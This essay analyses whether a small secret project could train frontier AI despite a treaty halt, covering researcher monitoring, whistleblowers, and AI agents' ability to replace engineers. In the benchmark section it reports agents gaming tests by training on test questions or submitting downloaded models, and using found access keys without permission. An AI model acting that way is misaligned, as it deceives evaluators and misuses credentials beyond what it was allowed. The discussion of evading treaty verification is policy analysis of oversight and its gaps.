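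Members of a secret project would also have good reasons to leave or report it. They could find well-paid lawful work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues add that members may fear superintelligence. That seems plausible for employees of AI companies, some of whose leaders have spoken publicly about the danger. But employees who believed a rival country was also cheating might feel justified in staying.

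### Academics and small groups

A private group can offer interesting work and a shared cause, but it cannot protect its members from prosecution and could rarely match a company's salaries. Secrecy would also keep academics from publishing, which their careers depend on.

This kind of group would also suffer the most from a lack of outside help, since both Arcee and EleutherAI's volunteers relied on such help. It would have to learn from published work and its own experiments, and the experiments would be slow on 16 chips. This is consistent with Scher's low expectations of rogue academics.

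However, a small group may not need to recruit anyone. Four colleagues who trained models together at a company, and who object to the treaty, would already have the experience Cottier thought a core team needed. Premise 4 is much more plausible for a group of beginners, who would have to persuade an experienced stranger to risk prison for little money. Even beginners might get some of what they need without hiring anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods are simple enough to reveal in a casual conversation. The 20 experts they consulted judged leaks through former employees to be feasible even for the least capable attackers they considered, such as one person with a few days and $1,000.

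A leaked method could give a group a trade secret, but the group would still need the engineering skill, data and computing power to use it. Even a visit to a working laboratory was often not enough for the laser builders Collins studied. A single conversation with an expert would probably save a group some experiments but not teach it how to interpret later ones.

### How an agreement could use the scarcity of people

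Inspectors could try to watch the people with the relevant skills as well as the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's own government could attend. Officials would also track where these researchers worked. Some organizations, including former AI laboratories, might have auditors on site.

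Whether regular interviews are practical depends on how many people they must cover. An interviewer who saw two people a week would see about 100 a year. At that rate, 50 interviewers could see all 5,000 technical staff of the top companies each year, and 700 could see everyone who attends the main conferences. Covering ten million people with basic knowledge would take 100,000 interviewers. Regular interviews are feasible for people who have worked at the frontier, but they would miss many of those able to repeat an older result.

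Whistleblowers could fill some of this gap. Scher and colleagues would ban retaliation against anyone who reported a violation in good faith, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also recommends rewards modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty leaves payment optional because some governments may see it as bribing their citizens to betray their country.

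Experts differ on how well these measures would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective and points to strong precedents. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, agree that governments could introduce them quickly but call their effectiveness unclear. Interviews fail if participants can lie convincingly, and whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Baker and colleagues were also considering projects with thousands of chips, so even their more hopeful conclusions may not apply to a group with 16 chips.

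A simple calculation shows how much the number of accomplices matters. Suppose that each member of a program has the same small chance p of reporting it in a given year, and that members decide independently. For n members, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the program in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 5% for five people, 26% for 30 and 87% for 200. This assumes that people decide independently. In reality they influence one another, and a group of close friends might be far more loyal than the staff of a large project. The calculation still suggests that whistleblowers are a serious threat to a large state project and a much smaller one to a private group. Lack of know-how is the stronger argument against small private groups succeeding, so the two safeguards partly make up for each other's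 weaknesses.

A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. Several people described the Shenzhen project to Reuters even though the authorities had classified it under national security, but by then the prototype had been finished for months, and the work continued afterward. A treaty would give inspectors a way to follow up such reports, but the inspectors would need the state concerned to cooperate or other governments to put pressure on it.

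### What a ban would do to the supply of researchers

Making the research a crime would probably discourage far more people than inspectors could interview. Scher expects most companies and individuals to obey the law and investors to withdraw. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

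A fall of that size would slow the field enormously, but one secret program might still go ahead. If the fall applied evenly to a pool of 20,000 people, between 200 and 2,000 would still be willing to do the work. Scher's estimate is of total effort, not the number of people, so applying it this way is a stretch. Many of those still willing might never find one another, and others might already work for a state. But a secret program that needs only four experienced people could succeed even if almost everyone else complied.

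### Civil liberties and a growing pool

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse some of the measures in their treaty, including tracking researchers. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. In his later paper, Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower channels among the least intrusive methods.

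The comparison with uncontrolled superintelligence may justify some monitoring, but it doesn't establish how much. Extending the list from 5,000 people towards 70,000 would add more researchers who had never worked at the frontier, and under a long treaty they might be monitored for most of their careers. The extension would also add the people most likely to be useful to a modest secret program. A government relying on premise 4 would therefore have to watch many people who had done nothing wrong, whereas a strict limit on chips affects few private individuals.

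The list would also go out of date as more people learned to train models. DeepSeek alone went from 223 credited authors to 356 in about a year. The draft treaty would slow this growth at the frontier by forbidding people to teach, supervise or publish prohibited research. People could still learn methods that are already public and practise on the smaller training runs that the treaty allows. After ten years, inspectors might have a good record of the people who worked at the frontier before the halt but a poor record of those who had learned the same methods since.

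### Experts who lose their work

A ban on frontier research would also end the jobs of some of the people most able to help a secret program. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed and left weapons scientists without secure work. In 1991 the United States began the Nunn–Lugar program to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states. The International Science and Technology Center grew out of it in 1994, to keep the weapons scientists in peaceful work and in contact with colleagues abroad. A 1992 American law also offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a sign that incentives, as well as penalties, could keep AI researchers away from banned work, and the visa law as a precedent for granting asylum to people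 with sensitive knowledge.

It is hard to know how much such grant programs achieve, because a scientist who accepts a grant and never works for a foreign weapons program may never have intended to. The programs' existence shows that governments took the danger seriously, but that is weaker evidence than a measured fall in the number of scientists who left.

AI engineers would in some ways be easier to support than the Soviet weapons scientists, who had to find new work in a collapsing economy. Many could move straight into lawful work, such as running existing models or building systems for medicine and robotics. The cost of helping the rest would be manageable, since paying all 5,000 technical staff of the top companies an assumed $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, and most of them would not need it. But AI staff are spread across private companies in several countries, so no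 single government could reach all of them. A Soviet weapons scientist who wanted to sell his skills also needed a buyer with a weapons program, while an AI engineer might need only a few colleagues and some chips.

Supporting experts in related work would also keep their skills fresh, so after a few years they would be more useful to a secret program than people who had left the field. Most governments would probably accept that risk in return for knowing where the experts were and giving them something to lose. Money would be least effective at keeping away researchers whose main ambition is to build the most capable systems possible, because a secret program could offer them a chance to keep trying.

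## Whether AI systems can replace experienced engineers

A group that can't recruit an experienced engineer might get similar help from an AI system. Premise 5 of the know-how argument, that AI systems cannot supply missing know-how, is the premise that has changed most. A few years ago a language model could explain how training works, but a person still had to do it. Now a model can do much of the work as an agent. An agent is a language model inside a program that repeatedly shows it what has happened so far and carries out the command it chooses. It can search the web, write training code, read logs, change settings and start a training run, and it can keep working for hours without a person.

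### Ten hours with one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a shortened record of one such session. The task was to make a small open-weight model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, better at writing short computer programs. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. It had one H100, an internet connection and ten hours, but no starter code, data or recommended settings.

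The agent first tested the model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then found a public dataset, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the test problems. Its first training run hit a time limit after almost six hours, with 38% of the work done. The agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, and the next run finished. The test program then crashed because a settings file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs an extra file because it also handles images, and downloaded it. The model then solved 28.7% of the problems, and one more round of training raised that to 37.3%. Using Claude cost $4.62.

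An engineer would have avoided the worst mistake, because the progress display would have shown within minutes that the first run needed nearly 15 hours. But the agent recovered from the mistake without help. It also correctly diagnosed the crash, the sort of small problem that can take a beginner an afternoon to solve.

### Scores on tests of AI research

The full benchmark has 28 tasks of this kind, pairing each of four small base models with each of seven tests. For comparison, Rank and colleagues used the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained, which average 51.1%, while the base models average 7.5%. The comparison is uneven because the developers used thousands of chip-hours but wanted a model that was good at everything, whereas an agent has only ten hours but can concentrate on one test.

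The best agent in March 2026 scored 23.2%. Most others scored below the 18.1% that the base models reach without further training when each question is preceded by a few worked examples. By November the scores were much higher, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from several Chinese universities and the technology company Alibaba. The paper presents a system of the same name, which adds planning and record-keeping to an ordinary agent.

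| Model doing the work | Weights | Published | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models as released) | – | March 2026 | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | March 2026 | 9.9% |
| GLM-5 | Open | March 2026 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | November 2026 | 31.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | November 2026 | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | November 2026 | 32.9% |
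| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | November 2026 | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | Open | November 2026 | 39.0% |
| The developers' own versions | – | March 2026 | 51.1% |

The November results leave out Claude Fable 5 and its successors, so they probably understate what the best agents can do. How agents compared with the developers also varied widely across the seven tests. In function calling, where a model has to write exact commands for other software, GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 94% and the developers' versions 85%. On the AIME mathematics competition, no agent's models reached 12%, while the developers' versions scored 29%. In creative writing, the best agent scored 37%, compared with 70% for the developers. Agents can already beat professionals at a narrow skill with an exact answer, but not at the skills that took the professionals longest to build.

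A group at the treaty's limit would easily have enough compute for this kind of work. All 28 tasks together take at most 280 chip-hours, or less than 18 hours on 16 H100s.

Two older benchmarks cover other parts of the job. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an agent has to reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference, given only the paper each time. It must understand the idea, write all the code and run the experiments. The papers' authors helped to divide the work into 8,316 separately gradable pieces. The best agent scored 21.0% in April 2025, and researchers with PhDs did better on the papers they tried.

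*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests work closer to pretraining. It is based on a contest in which hobbyists and researchers try to train a model the size of GPT-2 as fast as possible, and each record is public. In each of 19 tasks, an agent receives the program behind one record and has to match the next. Some versions include hints, ranging from an outline of the code to a description in the style of a research paper. The agents of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints. This was a bad result for anyone who hoped to automate training, because the improvements were already known and the hints partly explained them.

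Neither score is a useful guide to the agents of late 2026. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scores more than three and a half times as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. A more lasting limitation is that all three benchmarks use short runs. A ten-hour task can't show whether an agent would have noticed, two days into the SmolLM3 run, that the model was learning too slowly. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an account of agents managing a large pretraining run from start to finish without experienced engineers.

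### Good habits that software can supply

*TrainExplorer* finds that today's agents tend to stay with the first method they think of and adjust its details, when a different method might work better. It also finds that they change several things at once, such as the training examples and the way the software packs them, and then can't tell which change made the difference.

Experienced teams have learned to avoid the second mistake in particular. Hugging Face avoided it when it isolated the SmolLM3 seed error, and Arcee avoided it when it chose Trinity Large's design.

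The TrainExplorer system imposes these habits on the model. One agent reads a library of summaries from more than 300 research papers and lists methods to consider. Other agents propose an experiment, write the code and compare the result with the previous one. Each experiment may change only one component. TrainExplorer raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7% to 39.0%. In tests on the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the single-change rule.

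These are modest gains on small models, but they matter for the know-how argument. They show that an agent can be taught to change one thing at a time, a habit that people seem to acquire through years of frustration. Once someone has built the rule into a program, every copy of the agent follows it, so a group of beginners could benefit from the habit without having acquired it.

Agents also sometimes cheat, which beginners would find especially hard to handle. Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions, or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. The benchmark uses another language model to detect cheating and gives flagged runs the base model's score. A hidden group would need a similar check. Otherwise, if an agent trained on the test questions, the group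 would see an excellent score for a mediocre model and wouldn't discover the problem until it tried to use the model for something else.

### What experts achieve with agents

The most capable AI systems already do a large part of the work at leading companies. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

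The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

If progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out by how much in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

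Cotra estimates that doubling the pace at which models improve takes about ten times as much labour, but calls this very uncertain. Her figure is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's employees report informally. Three things raise the labour needed. First, a model's ability depends on both better methods and more training compute. AI assistance speeds up only the methods, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Second, finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing grows as before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Third, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour.

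The same reasoning suggests that a small secret program would gain much less than a factor of ten. When labour and computing matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Ten times the labour on the same chips would speed up discovery by a factor of about 3.2, but would not shorten the final run.

METR's assessment also bears on premise 1. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that it has know-how worth hiding and that rivals could use it just by reading about it.

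A programming project from May 2026 shows more clearly how an expert and a group of agents divide the work. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude finished the job in 11 days. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the new version and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

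Using Claude would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, roughly a third of what 16 H100s cost in 2025. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed a year. The new version introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. Sumner has reason to present the project favourably, because Anthropic owns Bun, employs him and made the model he was using, an early version of Claude Fable 5. But the code is in use, and his account includes the setbacks. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" in a July 2026 post.

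Sumner supplied most of the sophistication. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began overwriting one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. When they later wrote long comments to justify clumsy shortcuts, he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems like these.

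He also had a test suite with over a million checks, and the new version had to pass all of them. Parts of model training have similar checks, such as the 50-step comparison that Argonne teaches. But a team can't learn from any test suite whether its new model is as good as it should have been.

Anthropic's researchers and Sumner are experts, so neither case shows what a beginner would have achieved with the same agents. But both cases suggest that an experienced team could now be smaller. That weakens premise 4, since a smaller team means fewer people to recruit and fewer who might report the program.

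### Novices with a chatbot at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a large randomized trial in another field, with 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. These models already did well on written biology tests, so the trial is a reason not to infer from a model's test score that a beginner can make use of its answers.

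The comparison with laboratory work is rather unfair to AI, because an agent training a model on a computer can do the work itself and read the error messages directly. In a laboratory, AI can only advise, and a person has to carry out the advice by hand, notice what went wrong and describe it accurately. Collins calls the physical skills involved somatic tacit knowledge. The trial also used models more than a year older than today's, and with 153 people it could have missed a modest benefit.

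PostTrainBench tests agents that work without any human help. Someone who knew nothing about training could give an agent the same task and the same chip, leave it alone for ten hours and expect about the same result. The agents' scores are therefore a rough minimum for what a novice could get on these tasks, as long as the novice doesn't interfere.

The laboratory trial is more relevant to the parts of the work that an agent can't finish alone. A beginner choosing between two plausible explanations for a strange loss curve is in much the same position as a beginner in a laboratory looking at a cloudy flask. The agent can give a confident answer that the beginner has no good way to judge. A trial that gave novices a few chips, a current agent and two months to train a model would be far more informative than the biology result.

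### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are computer scientists who expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by people and organizations. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with a checkable result and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A score is easy to produce for a mathematics problem or a computer program, but very hard to produce for a choice of research direction.

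In METR's own tests, too, AI models kept improving quickly on checkable tasks but did poorly on some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new test for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

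Ordinary research work seems to lie somewhere between the two. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. It compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Real work is messier than a benchmark. Work at these companies is also harder than repeating a known result, so the shortfall could be smaller for a small secret program whose only goal is to repeat one.

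Model training includes both kinds of work. The table sorts its main tasks by how someone could check the result. The last column combines the evidence above with judgement, since no benchmark covers every row.

| Task | How to check the result | How well agents probably do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or adapting training code | Compare its numbers with a trusted version, in minutes | Very well |
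| Finding why a run is slow or has crashed | See whether the speed recovers, in minutes or hours | Well |
| Tuning settings on a small model | Read a test score, in hours | Well, and improving fast |
| Reproducing a published method | Compare with the published figure, in days | Poorly in 2025, probably much better now |
| Noticing that a normal-looking run is learning too slowly | Compare with a similar model at the same stage | Well if someone has set up the comparison, otherwise doubtful |
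| Choosing the design and data for a long run | Finish the run, in weeks or months | Adequately if they copy a proven recipe |
| Deciding what to try next, and which small results to trust | Often unclear even afterwards | Poorly |

Most of the faults in the SmolLM3 run belong in the upper half of the table, and an agent could have run the tests that isolated them. The hard part of finding the seed error was suspecting that anything was wrong. That is easier for an agent now than it was for Hugging Face, because the playbook recommends comparing a model with an earlier one, and an agent can make that comparison every day without getting bored.

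Premise 5 already looks false, or close to it, for a group that copies a published recipe on familiar hardware. It is still plausible for a group that wants to go beyond the recipe, because that group has to make the decisions in the last two rows, where agents are weakest and an experienced engineer's judgement matters most.

A group with more chips can check more of its work by experiment. With 1,000 chips, it can settle a disagreement about data by training the model both ways, but with 16 it doesn't have time and has to rely on someone's judgement. AI agents therefore help most where chips are plentiful, and a group at the treaty's limit would still need the judgement that agents lack.

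### Hosted assistants and private ones

A hidden group could use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Where the model runs matters more to an inspector than the difference in ability between the two.

A model provider can read what customers send, refuse requests and close accounts. Customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. Gergely, who writes the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model used for the Bun project later became unavailable because of American export controls. A program that relied on such a model to find faults every day could lose it in the middle of a run.

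Under a treaty, governments could require AI providers to look for banned work. Scher lists monitoring what AI systems are asked to do as one way to verify an agreement, and says that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A single question about a data loader would reveal little, because someone working on an approved run could ask the same thing. An agent that managed a whole cluster would reveal much more, because it would send the provider the logs, the code and the number of chips week after week. The more a hidden group relied on a hosted agent, the more likely the provider would be to recognise what the group was doing.

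Nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model that runs on private hardware. Until recently that didn't matter much for this kind of work. In the March results, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than leaving the base model unchanged. By November, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were within five points of GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the improvement may come from the software used to run the models, since the March tests ran open-weight models mostly in a general-purpose program called OpenCode and the November tests used Claude Code. One OpenAI model had scored less than half as much in OpenCode as in OpenAI's own program.

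The remaining gap is narrower than it looks from the averages. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven tests, including both mathematics tests, and almost matched it in programming. It fell behind mainly because it scored 10% on function calling, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the best open-weight models are generally four to eight months behind the closed ones, a private assistant is now about as useful for these tasks as the best hosted one was in the spring or summer.

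Running a private assistant takes up chips that the group needs for training. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 400 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the group would have to give up at least five chips. That is almost a third of a 16-chip cluster but only half a percent of a 1,000-chip one, which gives larger clusters another advantage. Smaller models need far less hardware but are less capable.

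### If an agreement froze AI at today's level

An international halt would stop developers from training better models, but it would not remove existing ones. Scher assumes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to serve their current models. People who have downloaded an open-weight model would still have it. Premise 5 therefore has to remain true throughout the agreement, even if a secret program uses the best AI assistants available when the agreement takes effect.

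Those assistants could also become more useful without further training. GLM-4.7 scored 7.5% on PostTrainBench with OpenCode, but *TrainExplorer* cites a score of 33.4% for the same model with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent create training examples. Other differences between the two tests may explain some of the increase, but it shows that a low score can understate what a model could do with better software. The draft treaty would ban research that advances frontier AI, but tools for managing experiments or preparing data look much like ordinary software, so inspectors would find it difficult to decide which tools the ban covers.

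A saved model would also slow the loss of know-how during a long halt. Engineers who ran large training jobs will retire or forget the details. An open-weight model keeps whatever it learned from their papers, manuals and logbooks, and will work just as well in 20 years on suitable hardware. It learned only from what people wrote down, so it would preserve trade secrets that leaked and skills that someone taught, but much less of the judgement that experts never put into words.

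Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Interviews and whistleblower rewards might expose a team of engineers, but they would not reveal how many agents the team was using. He therefore lists two further measures: preventing the development of AI that can do AI research, and preventing its spread. The second measure comes too late for models like Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Governments that want premise 5 to hold would have to act before developers release the next such models.
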